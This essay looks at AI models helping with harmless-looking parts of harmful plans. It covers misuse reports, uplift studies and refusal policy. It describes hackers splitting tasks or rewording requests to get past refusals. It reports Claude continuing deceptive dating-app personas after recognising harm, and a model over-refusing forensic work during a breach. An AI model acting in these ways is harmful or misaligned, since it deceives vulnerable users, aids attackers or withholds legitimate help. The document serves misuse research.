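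A rule that models should always demand proof would be too simple, because a model may be unable to verify the proof it receives. One researcher in the logs, whom Talos judged to be legitimate, had given the model a file listing which systems a company had authorised people to test and which were off limits. The model readily cooperated and helped record more than forty findings. A detailed file takes more effort to invent than a one-sentence claim, but the model could not verify either. Even with access to users' files, Talos had trouble telling whether some of them were working for a real client or had made one up.

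When models refuse requests on suspicion, they also hinder the people who defend these systems. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this a "safety penalty" and cites a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during which the firm's main cloud-based model refused to analyse the forensic data.

### The cases closest to a strictly hidden purpose

A few recent cases are closer to one in which a careful reader would also have helped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than twenty dating apps. The studio advertised the people on the apps as real, but Claude played about three in four of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid for further messages after using up an allowance.

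Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and Anthropic says that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". This is plausible, because an honest companion app could send Claude very similar text. Many people enjoy talking to an invented character that they know is an AI. Whether a user knows depends on what the app's advertising said, which was not part of the conversation.

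However, they might not send identical text. The studio told the personas never to reveal that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. An honest app might give some of these instructions to keep the fiction going, but a careful reader would at least have wondered about them. In a small number of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, sometimes after a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but carried on in character. Those were failures of values or judgment, because the purpose was neither hidden nor overlooked and nobody had offered an excuse.

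For most of the exchanges, though, this may be the best recorded example of intent-blind assistance. It also seems to meet the requirement that the harmless work be hard to get done otherwise. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks. A person typing one message a minute for eight hours a day would write 480 a day, so the studio would have needed about 350 people working every day.

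The same report describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The manager asked for supplier searches, price enquiries and tender documents, which Anthropic calls "individually mundane" requests. But the manager also had Claude help write briefings that openly described the arrangement as a way around European trade controls. The price enquiries did not reveal this purpose, and Claude could have connected them to the briefings only if both appeared in the same context.

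Some of Anthropic's other cases show that a model's response can depend heavily on how openly a request states its aim. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two Iranian surveillance units, but the company's safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. Another Iranian user made ten openly malicious requests for every one that Claude granted, and had more success with smaller pieces of work. Anthropic describes these pieces as individually benign, which seems too generous in places. They included a counterfeit login page that passed on people's passwords, and a careful observer could object to that without seeing the rest of the project.

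Talos faced a similar difficulty with Hephaestus, a hacking toolkit whose operators broke into systems mainly in Southeast Asia. The toolkit divided the work into narrow, neutrally worded tasks for several AI agents, none of which had the whole objective. Talos found little or no sign that any of them objected, and it says that they acted "without realizing the full operational context". This may be true of every agent, but it does not settle whether the purpose was hidden or overlooked. An agent working on someone else's computer system can reasonably ask whether the owner has agreed, even when the task is neutrally worded. Some of the tasks may have looked harmless even to a careful reader, while others may have contained warning signs that the agents missed.

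People can be in the same position as these agents. Anthropic compares some of its biology cases to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody had told them what the programme was for. Anthropic adds that some scientists who use Claude may likewise not know the aims of their own research. If so, a model that asked them about their purpose would get a sincere, detailed answer that was wrong, and checking their honesty would not reveal the error.

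A smaller case came to light in October 2026. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives set up to influence opinion in Latin America. The centre hired local people to do research who, OpenAI found, apparently "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". They worked in good faith and produced much of what the centre published. They still did not find out, though they presumably had years of experience with employers and contacts outside the job, which a model in a single conversation does not have.

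### Which cases come to light

These cases cannot show that strictly hidden purposes are rare, because a developer can report only the misuse it discovers, and it usually discovers misuse because something looked wrong. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, all found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. An account that sent only plain requests would be the least likely to appear in such a collection. The published case studies are an even narrower selection, since Anthropic chose the examples in its September report because they were notable and says they are not typical.

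Hidden purposes are sometimes discovered. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes looking at patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges with a model, which can connect requests that reveal nothing separately. Visible activity can also lead investigators to hidden activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a false think tank, a website of misattributed academic work and an index that rated countries in Russia's favour.

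In other cases the decisive information comes from outside. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from an investigative group, All Eyes on Wagner. Most of the material looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, though some did not. When Claude pointed out that a scheme for scoring staff was politically weighted, the user gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scheme. Without a tip or a visible lead, the developer has no more reason than the model to suspect anything.

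The Talos logs avoid part of this problem, because the researchers did not depend on a developer having caught anyone. But the logs are biased in another way, because they come from people careless enough to leave their files exposed. People who hide their files well probably hide their purposes well too. So although most users in the logs offered thin excuses, the logs cannot show that most criminals do.

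Misuse may also move to places where developers cannot see it. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security expert Schneier (2025) predicted that within a year criminals would run models on their own computers and developers would lose this kind of visibility. That has happened only in part. One user in the Talos study switched to an uncensored model after a refusal. The designer of a surveillance system in Mali used Claude to build it, but its end users ran it on local models. Yet Axios reported in August 2026 that hackers still relied mostly on closed models, which run on their developers' systems. Talos' sample may exaggerate that reliance, since it drew heavily on the logs of tools that connect to such models.

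Sorting recorded cases into hidden and overlooked purposes can also go wrong because investigators read a conversation after learning what it was for, which makes hints much easier to notice. The instruction to deflect video calls looks sinister in an account of a dating fraud but might look routine in the settings of a companion app. Hindsight therefore makes purposes seem more visible than they were. Developers' summaries may err the other way, since a model looks better if nobody could have seen the purpose than if the model missed it.

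A fairer test would use readers who did not know the outcome. They would see only the text the model had, mixed with similar text from honest users, and try to pick out the harmful requests. If they could do so reliably, the model had overlooked something, and if they did no better than chance, the purpose was hidden, at least from readers like them. The published reports on the fraudulent job applications and the espionage campaign include too little of the original exchanges for outsiders to run this test.

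## Uplift and how it is measured

Uplift is the difference between what a person achieves with a model and what the same person would have achieved without it. In any real case, only one of the two happens. The investigators who studied the dating apps and the hackers' logs could see what people did with AI but could only guess what they would have managed without it. Researchers who want to measure uplift therefore have to set up the comparison themselves.

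*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful capability uplift as "the marginal advantage a determined user gains" from a model, compared with using published documents, search engines and ordinary software. It also says that experiments measuring this uplift are scarce, and that those from AI companies often had too few participants or no control group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that people who study human performance use the word more broadly, for any measurable improvement that comes from having AI, whatever the person uses it for. The broader sense matters here because the model cannot distinguish help with a benign part of a harmful plan from ordinary help, so experiments on ordinary work are also evidence about such help.

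### A formula and its baseline

The simplest formula comes from Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They compare two models. The strong one is capable and refuses harmful requests that people put to it directly, while the weak one complies with such requests but is much less able. For a set of malicious tasks $T$, let $r_{\text{attack}}(T)$ be the share that an asker completes with the strong model's help, and let $r_{\text{weak}}(T)$ be the share that the weak model completes when asked outright. The uplift is the difference:

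$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T).$$

Suppose someone lists fifty small frauds that the jam contest forbids, such as passing off a shop's recipe as a grandmother's. The weak model alone does 10 of them (20%) well enough to fool the judges. When a strong model helps with parts that look harmless, the cheat succeeds at 32 (64%). The uplift is the difference between the two rates, 44 percentage points.

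There is no human being in this formula. In Brown and colleagues' tests a program plays the asker, and the weak model stands in for everything the asker could have done otherwise. A real cheat might have better alternatives than a weak model, and then the answer changes (all the figures are invented):

| What the cheat would use instead | Success without the assistant | Success with it | Uplift |
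|---|---|---|---|
| A weak, unrestricted model | 20% | 64% | 44 points |
| A web search | 30% | 64% | 34 points |
| A newer open-weight model | 55% | 64% | 9 points |
| A friend who judges jam contests | 60% | 64% | 4 points |

The assistant does the same work in every row, but a company could report an uplift of 4 points and a critic could report 44, both with correct arithmetic, by using different baselines. An uplift figure therefore means little until we know the baseline, which is whatever the person would have used instead of the assistant.

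Studies usually measure uplift against what people can do with the internet alone. In its trials, Anthropic gave one group basic internet resources and another group Claude as well, because it considered the most easily accessible alternative the right comparison. Few studies use help from an expert friend as the baseline. In a large laboratory trial described below, the organisers blocked email and messaging and let participants read discussion forums but not post on them. These conditions fairly represent someone working alone, but a person who could call an expert friend would probably gain less from AI than the trial measured.

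Other AI models are the most contentious baseline, particularly when a company is about to publish an open-weight model, which people can download and run without its supervision. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging such a release by its marginal risk compared with existing tools and closed models. That's reasonable for a single release, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that it fails over a series of releases. Suppose a web search gives the cheat a 30% success rate, and five successive models each add five percentage points. Each developer can truthfully report an uplift of five points, and a rule that allowed anything under ten points would pass all five releases, even though together they raise the cheat's success rate from 30% to 55%.

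According to the same recommendations, a company can quickly withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall published weights. This makes closed models a risky baseline for measuring the uplift from open ones. Suppose a developer publishes its model's weights because a closed model already offers the same help. If the closed model's owner then tightens its safeguards, the open release will have added a great deal of uplift.

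A comparison between models can still be informative if it is clear about what it compares. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The pilot randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program run faster. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the uplift from having the newer model instead of the older one. The uplift compared with working without AI would presumably be larger, but the pilot had no group without AI.

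### When the parts depend on one another

The formula treats each task as a whole, but an assistant giving intent-blind help sees only a part. Researchers generally can't measure uplift on the whole task by scoring each answer separately and adding up the scores.

Suppose the jam contest accepts an entry only if it has a jar of jam, a label, a recipe card and a completed form, and a contestant gets each from a different helper. After the first three helpers have supplied their items, the contestant still has no valid entry, so their help has added nothing if measured by results. The fourth helper supplies the form and appears to have added everything. If the helpers had come in the opposite order, the one with the jam would have got all the credit. Averaging over every possible order gives each helper a quarter of the credit (economists call this average the Shapley value). This seems fairer,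 but it divides the credit and doesn't measure what any one answer did.

Chances of success behave in a similar way. If a plan needs all of its parts and they succeed or fail independently, its chance of success is the product of theirs. Say that a contestant has a 90% chance of managing each of two parts and a 10% chance of managing each of the other two. The whole entry then has a chance of

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0081,$$

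or under 1%. Help that raises one of the hard parts to 90% brings the total to about 7%, a gain of 6.5 points. Help with the other hard part alone would also add 6.5 points. Someone scoring the two answers separately would expect a gain of 13 points from both. In fact both together bring the chance to about 66%, a gain of nearly 65 points.

When parts can replace one another, adding their separate scores overstates the combined gain instead of understating it. Suppose the contestant needs only a label and has two ways of getting one, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 19%. Raising either to 90% makes the total 91%, a gain of 72 points. Raising both makes it 99%, a gain of 80 points, but the separate scores add up to an impossible 144.

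Refusals therefore affect the two kinds of plan very differently. When the contestant needs all four parts, a helper who declines one of the hard ones cuts the chance of success from 66% to 7%. When there are two ways to get a label, declining to help with one of them cuts the chance only from 99% to 91%. An assistant that cannot see the plan's purpose usually cannot tell how much its help matters, because a request for a label looks the same whether the label is the last thing the contestant needs or one of several spares.

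Jones and colleagues conclude that testing models for misuse one at a time is inadequate, because people can combine the work of several. Risk modellers try to address this by modelling the whole plan. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which the chance of one step can depend on the outcome of others. The modellers first estimate every value as if AI played no significant part, then adjust the values for AI and compare the totals. According to the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the estimates without AI come from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgment. This method combines the probabilities correctly, but its results depend on the accuracy of many separate estimates.

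Experimenters can get some of the same benefit by recording success at several points in the work, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, recommends. The study calls the notion of uplift "not well defined" and argues against treating it as a yes-or-no question. If a model helped everyone complete the first three of four parts but not the last, a yes-or-no result at the end would not record that help, which might matter a great deal to someone who could already do the fourth part.

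### A benchmark built to show uplift

Brown and colleagues found two faults in earlier tests of misuse. First, the tests were too easy. A web search or an unrestricted open-weight model was enough to solve most of the tasks, so $r_{\text{weak}}$ was already high and a strong model could add little.

The second fault affects the tests that were hard enough. Their questions concerned dangerous subjects, but most only came close to misuse, and models answered them freely. Two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading collection. A test like this can measure what a model knows, but it can't show whether somebody could get help that the model is trained to refuse, because the model refuses almost none of the questions.

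Their own benchmark keeps a question only if it meets three criteria:

1. Weak models cannot answer it, and do about as well as random guessing.
2. Strong models with safety training refuse it.
3. Strong models without such safeguards can answer it.

The third criterion excludes questions that nobody could answer. Without it, a low score might mean only that the task was impossible. Few questions meet all three criteria. Brown and colleagues began with 4,800 machine-written candidates and ended up with 50 questions on biology, along with some on cybersecurity. They found that the weak model did much better on these questions when it had strong models' answers to harmless-looking requests than when it worked alone. This was true even for strong models that refused nearly all of the questions when asked directly.

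This is the most direct evidence that the fourth premise can hold, since the help came in pieces that looked benign and the weak model could not have supplied it. But Brown and colleagues picked questions that the weak model got wrong and strong models got right, which makes a large gap likely. Their result shows that such uplift exists, which is all the argument needs, but it does not estimate how common uplift is among the things that malicious people actually want. The answer key is also whatever several strong models agreed on, and the questions are multiple-choice, so they do not test the ability to carry out a plan.

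The first criterion also goes out of date. The weak models in the main tests were open-weight models from 2024, and an open-weight model available today may easily answer questions they could not. When that happens, the baseline rises and the measured uplift falls, even though the asker is no worse off.

### Trials with novices

To measure what a model adds to a person's abilities, researchers have to test people. In a randomised trial, they randomly assign participants to a group with AI or a group without it, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

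*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. In it, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on work with viruses, without human guidance. Seventy-seven had the internet and the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) did so, a difference well within what chance would produce.

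This result does not rule out uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished in either group that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (success less likely with AI) to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, but most of that progress did not show up in the final count.

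The models may not have helped more because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through hands-on practice and can't easily get from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations and found another explanation, which is that the models had often given wrong advice. In one task, people had to choose materials on a computer before doing the practical work. The original records suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly and only 12 of them had then succeeded, so the practical work seemed to be the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate in the practical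 part may have been as high as 41%, not 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

The gains are larger when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on difficult biology questions and programming problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Assignment was not fully random, because ten participants alternated between having AI and not having it. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices' involvement lowered performance.

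A trial in cybersecurity gave a result closer to the laboratory one. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the research organisation RAND gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges, half of them with AI and half without. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* that the differences in completing whole challenges were mostly not statistically significant, and that almost nobody in either group finished the harder ones. RAND then ran the same challenges with AI agents available in April 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agents solved every challenge in under an hour, with little guidance and no expert instructions, for less than 20 dollars in total. The second study had no human control group and its target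 systems were not actively defended, but people in the first trial had spent up to eight hours failing at the same challenges. A small uplift measured with the chatbots of 2025 is therefore poor evidence about the agents of late 2026.

All of these trials test open help, so they bear only indirectly on help with a hidden purpose. Hong and colleagues' participants could tell the model exactly what they were trying to do, and the models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology. Someone hiding a purpose has to leave out any details that would reveal it, and the model may need those details to give good advice. This suggests that help is less useful when the purpose is hidden. But half of the participants who had AI in the hacking trial ran into refusals, which a request that looked benign would have avoided. A more direct test could compare three groups on a harmless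 task: one whose assistant is told the goal, one whose assistant is given only separate parts of the task, and one with only the internet.

Another difference is that a person with a hidden purpose often has a plan already and wants help with a piece of it. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) try to separate help in making a plan from help in improving one. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.) One group plans without a model on the first day and revises the plan with a model on the second. A second group never has a model, and a third has one from the start. They compare the third group with the first-day work of the other two to measure "generative uplift", and compare the first group's two days to measure "revisionist uplift". Revisionist uplift is closer to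 what someone who needs one missing part would get, but its measurement is weaker. No group revises its plan without a model, so some of the improvement may come simply from having a second day.

### What the asker already knows

An experiment on ordinary office skills suggests that AI can give real uplift on harmless tasks. This is evidence against the factual part of the objection that help with the harmless parts of a plan gives no real uplift because anyone can get such work done elsewhere. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly gave or denied AI to 673 final-year IT apprentices in Germany. AI raised productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks deliberately set beyond anything in their training, which many of them could not have done as well alone. The gains tended to be larger where the apprentices did worst without AI.

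The logs that Talos collected from hackers' computers also support the objection. Talos concluded that a person's existing skill largely determined what they got out of AI. Unskilled users could make malicious programs that technically worked, but the programs did little and the users could not improve them. Skilled users built far more effective systems than the researchers had thought possible. If a model mostly multiplies what people can already do, doing harmless pieces of work for someone with no skill may add very little.

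The same pattern appears when a plan fails unless every part succeeds. Suppose a plan has four parts, and a model raises the chance of success at one of them from 10% to 90%. For a novice with a 10% chance at each of the other three, the chance that the whole plan succeeds rises from 0.01% to 0.09%. For someone with a 90% chance at each of the other three, it rises from about 7% to about 66%. The same help adds 729 times as much to the second person's chance of success.

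Some of the people in the logs fit this description. The operator who was checking tens of millions of email addresses understood bulk mail well, including how providers limit it and how senders build a reputation, but was a novice or intermediate programmer. Talos judged another operator to be better at running break-ins than at writing the software for them. The objection fails for such people because each had most of a plan and lacked one part. For the email operator, much of that part was ordinary software engineering.

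Talos had no comparison group, so its logs show how much people achieved with AI, not how much AI added. The skilled users might have built much the same things more slowly without it. RAND's hacking trial did have a comparison, and its results may point the other way. On the easiest challenge, AI raised completion by 18 points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds, though Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence for a larger effect among novices as limited. The two findings may be compatible, because people who can already nearly complete a fixed challenge have little room to improve, whereas a skilled hacker with an open-ended project can keep building more. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also finds mixed evidence in biology and suggests that the size of the effect may depend on the user's prior knowledge.

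The user's skill may also matter less than it did. The agents that RAND tested in April 2026 did the work themselves instead of advising a person, so the user's ability to follow advice mattered little. That weakens the objection for novices too, at least for work that an agent can finish on a computer.

Most of these trials recruit novices and report an average, so they are poorly suited to finding people who need only one harmless part to succeed. Suppose that out of a hundred people with a plan, ninety-five lack so much that they would fail even with an assistant's help, and five lack only the part it supplies. The help would take those five from failure to success, but the average uplift would be only five percentage points, which a trial with about 75 people in each group would probably miss.

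## Dual-use information and the choice of a policy for all askers

Debates about risky requests to AI models often concern dual-use information, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. The problem resembles that of intent-blind help, because in both cases an honest person and a malicious one may send the model the same words. The two problems differ in what a careful reader can see, and a method that handles one may do little for the other.

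The term "dual use" comes from export control. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc of civilian goods that an army could also use, such as computers and machine tools. More than forty states still coordinate such controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996. In the 2000s the term spread to the life sciences, where the concern was more about knowledge than goods. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to control mice reported that they had accidentally made a mouse virus deadlier. In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council warned that research meant to improve health could also help bioterrorists. The US government adopted an oversight policy for "dual use research of concern" in 2012.

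Someone who understands the subject can recognise the danger in a dual-use answer by reading it. A model giving such an answer can therefore identify the possible harm, but not whether this asker intends it. When a model supplies a benign part of a harmful plan, it has no sign of danger to respond to, because the danger appears only when somebody combines that part with others.

*WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models answer people looking for information, shows how naturally graders look for danger in the answer itself. Under its rubric, an answer scores 1 for dual use if its content has no conceivable pathway to harms such as fraud or violence, and 0 if a harmful person is "measurably closer to their goal after reading the response than before". The two tests usually agree for dual-use answers, but they can conflict when the answer supplies a benign part of a harmful plan.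 Such an answer may bring someone closer to a harmful goal by a route that nobody could find in the text, so a grader who sees only the answer will give it a 1.

### Three requests at the jam contest

Suppose a contestant asks an assistant how judges tell shop-bought jam from homemade. A good answer would describe the jam's set, its colour and the size of the fruit pieces. Both stewards trying to catch cheats and cheats trying to fool them need this information. The answer is dual-use whoever asks for it, because any reader can see both uses.

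Another contestant asks for a drawing of a damson branch to put on a label. Even a jam expert could not find a danger in the drawing by studying it. It is a benign part because it helps a cheat only once it is on a jar of supermarket jam.

Asking how to get a printed label off a glass jar without leaving any glue is a borderline request. Thrifty people who reuse jars ask this all the time, and a careful observer would probably see nothing wrong with it. But a steward who has caught three people soaking the labels off supermarket jars would recognise a step in a familiar trick and consider the answer dual-use.

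So the boundary moves as people learn more about harmful plans. If the village newsletter reported the trick, a model later trained on the newsletter might recognise the question. Regulators draw on this kind of knowledge when they list ingredients as well as finished products. Wybitul points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention covers precursors, the substances used to make the controlled compounds, and takes this as evidence that experts can sometimes divide a dangerous subject into components and rate each one. But people have to understand a plan before they can list its components, so a list does little about a new plan. It also does little about something like the drawing, which honest people want so often that a steward would learn nothing from a warning attached to it.

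### One answer for a thousand senders

A model can't tell honest and malicious senders of the same text apart, so it has to pick one way of responding to all of them. Askell and Carlsmith say this explicitly in Claude's constitution, published in January 2026. *Living constitutions*, a paper from November 2026, still treats that document as current.

They suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and ask what response would be best given all of them. They describe Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices". Their example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. A few of the thousand may mean harm, but most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is useful and easy to find. They think Claude can probably explain which chemicals to keep apart and why.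 They want it to be more hesitant if the message asks for detailed instructions for making such gases, because that is a request for something more plainly harmful.

The exercise needs a way to weigh the harm done by a few senders against the good done to the rest. Askell and Carlsmith list eight considerations that affect how much a possible harm should count. Four concern its size and likelihood: how probable it is given the plausible reasons for the request, how severe and reversible it would be, how many people it would affect, and how much difference Claude's help would make. The others are whether the person affected consented, how vulnerable the people involved are, whether Claude would cause the harm directly or only help somebody who did, and how responsible Claude would be. They weigh these against the educational, creative, economic, emotional and social value of answering.

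The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, calls this part of the document very good "but also very vague", and asks how anyone is to balance the factors. The post doesn't offer an answer. Askell and Carlsmith's general defence is that good judgment can adapt to situations that rules often fail to anticipate. They also think that training a model on a narrow, unexplained rule can change its character more broadly. A model taught to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. They accept that relying on judgment makes a model's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate.

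The thousand-sender exercise also has a basis in decision theory. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, thezvi argues that Anthropic implicitly relies on functional decision theory, under which an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed function and asks which output would have the best results. The theory fits a language model's situation unusually well because the same model answers every copy of the message.

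### The weighing as a rule

Askell and Carlsmith give no formula, but a simple one captures much of what they describe. Let $p$ be the share of senders who are malicious and $b$ the benefit of the answer to an honest sender. Let $u$ be the amount by which the answer raises a malicious sender's chance of causing harm, and $H$ the size of that harm, in the same units as $b$. The model should answer if

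$$(1 - p) \times b > p \times u \times H.$$

Suppose that one sender in a thousand is malicious ($p = 0.001$), that an honest sender gains one unit from the answer ($b = 1$), and that the answer adds one percentage point to a malicious sender's chance of success ($u = 0.01$). If the harm would be 10,000 units, the 999 honest senders in every thousand gain 999 units in total and the malicious one adds 100 units of expected harm, so the model should answer. If the harm would be 10,000,000 units, the expected harm is 100,000 units and the model should decline, although this turns away 999 honest people because of one who would probably have failed anyway.

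With $b$ and $u$ unchanged, the largest harm at which the model should still answer depends on the mix of senders:

| Malicious senders | Largest harm at which to answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 100,000,000 units |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99,900 units |
| 1 in 2 | 100 units |
| 3 in 5 | about 67 units |

The first and last rows correspond to two remarks in the constitution. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. They consider other tasks fine even if most of the people asking intend harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the remaining users is large.

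The most similar published rule concerns computer security. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) estimate the danger of a response from how much it raises an attacker's chance of success and how much harm the attack would do. They weigh this against how much the response could help defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. This frequency is a rough indicator of $p$, since a request that defenders rarely make is more likely to come from an attacker.

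Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused a request and then agreed to the same actions when the introductory words changed. They then had experts label requests by their technical content and ignore the stated intent. Askell and Carlsmith give stated reasons more weight, even unverified ones. Both positions fit the rule but differ on how much an easily made statement should change the estimate of $p$.

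The two sides of the calculation also need different kinds of evidence. Linder and colleagues observe that the benefits to defenders build up over many users, while a small fraction of attacks does a disproportionate share of the harm. The typical harm can therefore be misleading. Suppose 99 out of every 100 malicious senders would each do 1,000 units of harm if they succeeded, and the remaining one would do 10 million. A model that used the typical figure of 1,000 would answer, because that is far below the limit of 99,900 in the table. But the average is 100,990 units, just over the limit, so the model should decline.

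The rule doesn't remove the vagueness that thezvi complains of, because somebody still has to estimate the numbers. Errors in them multiply, so if the estimates of $p$, $u$ and $H$ are each ten times too low, the estimate of expected harm is a thousand times too low, and correcting it would reverse the decision to answer at 10,000 units. If each is ten times too high, the refusal at 10,000,000 units was a mistake. Anthropic can observe real senders, so it is better placed than Claude to estimate some of them.

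The rule also ignores Claude's character and whether Claude causes a harm directly or helps somebody else cause it, both of which matter to Askell and Carlsmith. If detailed instructions for making a dangerous gas were so easy to find that $u$ was close to zero, the rule would favour providing them. Askell and Carlsmith would still object if Claude did so without hesitation. For the gravest cases, such as weapons that could kill large numbers of people, they give Claude absolute prohibitions instead of asking it to weigh harms and benefits, which is sensible where one bad estimate could be catastrophic.

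### When askers know the policy

So far $p$ has been a fixed number, but a policy can change who sends a message. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi discusses a user who claims to be a nurse and asks about medications and overdoses. People find out which claims get the answer they want and tell others, so the model needs a method that works "even if users largely know what it is".

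Suppose the assistant explains how judges detect shop-bought jam only to people who say they are stewards. At first, a hundred stewards and one cheat make this claim. Once other cheats hear about the rule, a hundred stewards and a hundred cheats make it. With $b$ and $u$ as before, the largest harm at which the assistant should answer falls from 10,000 units to 100. A policy chosen for the first group of senders may therefore be a bad one for the second, even though both groups send the same message.

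Thezvi would trust a user's claim to be a nurse only with signals that are hard to fake, such as a long chat history in which the user credibly comes across as one. This makes lying harder but doesn't rule it out, since the user writes that history too.

Publishing the policy makes it easier to exploit, but people also have an interest in knowing the rules that an assistant applies to them. In the web version of the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith's section on intentions and context, which contains the thousand-sender exercise, is collapsed by default because Anthropic expects it to interest few people. The legal scholar Yuval Shany objects that this assumption about what people want to read is "neither obvious nor explained" (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). There is little to gain from making a good policy hard to find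 if it has to work even when people know it.

None of this affects the label requests much. A cheat who wants a drawing of a damson branch doesn't need to claim to be anyone in particular. Since knowing the policy doesn't help the cheat, the assistant would gain nothing by keeping it secret.

### Responses between helping and refusing

The philosopher William MacAskill, whom thezvi quotes, would like future versions of the constitution to discuss responses other than helping and refusing, such as asking for clarification, objecting before complying, or requiring a delay. The rule extends easily to these if the model estimates $b$ and $u$ for each response and chooses the one with the largest value of $(1 - p) \times b - p \times u \times H$, where refusing counts as zero.

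Suppose the harm is 500,000 units and one sender in a thousand is malicious. The full answer brings an average benefit of about 1 unit per sender and an expected harm of 5, so refusing is better. A partial answer that keeps 80% of the benefit but only a tenth of the added risk brings about 0.8 units of benefit and 0.5 of harm, which is better than either. (Safe-completion training also looks for useful answers of this kind.)

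This works for dual-use answers because the danger is in the answer, and a model that can recognise it may be able to leave it out. The assistant could tell a contestant that judges look closely at texture without describing exactly how they identify shop jam. It can't do the same with the picture of the damson branch, because drawing fewer leaves would make it worse for everybody without making it safer.

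### What the asker already holds

The most serious difficulty with using the rule for benign parts is that $u$ depends on what the asker already has. Write $S$ for the asker's existing skills, materials and finished work. Then

$$u(S) = P(\text{success} \mid S \text{ and the answer}) - P(\text{success} \mid S),$$

and the rule needs the average of $u(S)$ over all the malicious people who send the message. For some dual-use answers a model can make a reasonable guess at this average, because the answer itself supplies much of what a malicious person would need. Linder and colleagues estimate it from the share of the attack that the response carries out and the expertise the attacker would otherwise need. A benign part may be worth nothing to one person and complete the plan of another, as happens when a plan fails unless every part succeeds.

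Suppose a benign part raises the chance of success by 60 percentage points for a malicious sender who has all the other parts, and does not help other malicious senders. If one malicious sender in a hundred has the other parts, the average $u$ is 0.006. With $p = 0.001$ and $b = 1$, the model should answer as long as the harm is below 166,500 units. If only one in ten thousand has them, the limit is about 16.6 million. For a plan that would do a million units of harm, the model should therefore decline in the first case and answer in the second. The request is identical in both cases, so the model cannot learn from it how many malicious senders have the other parts.

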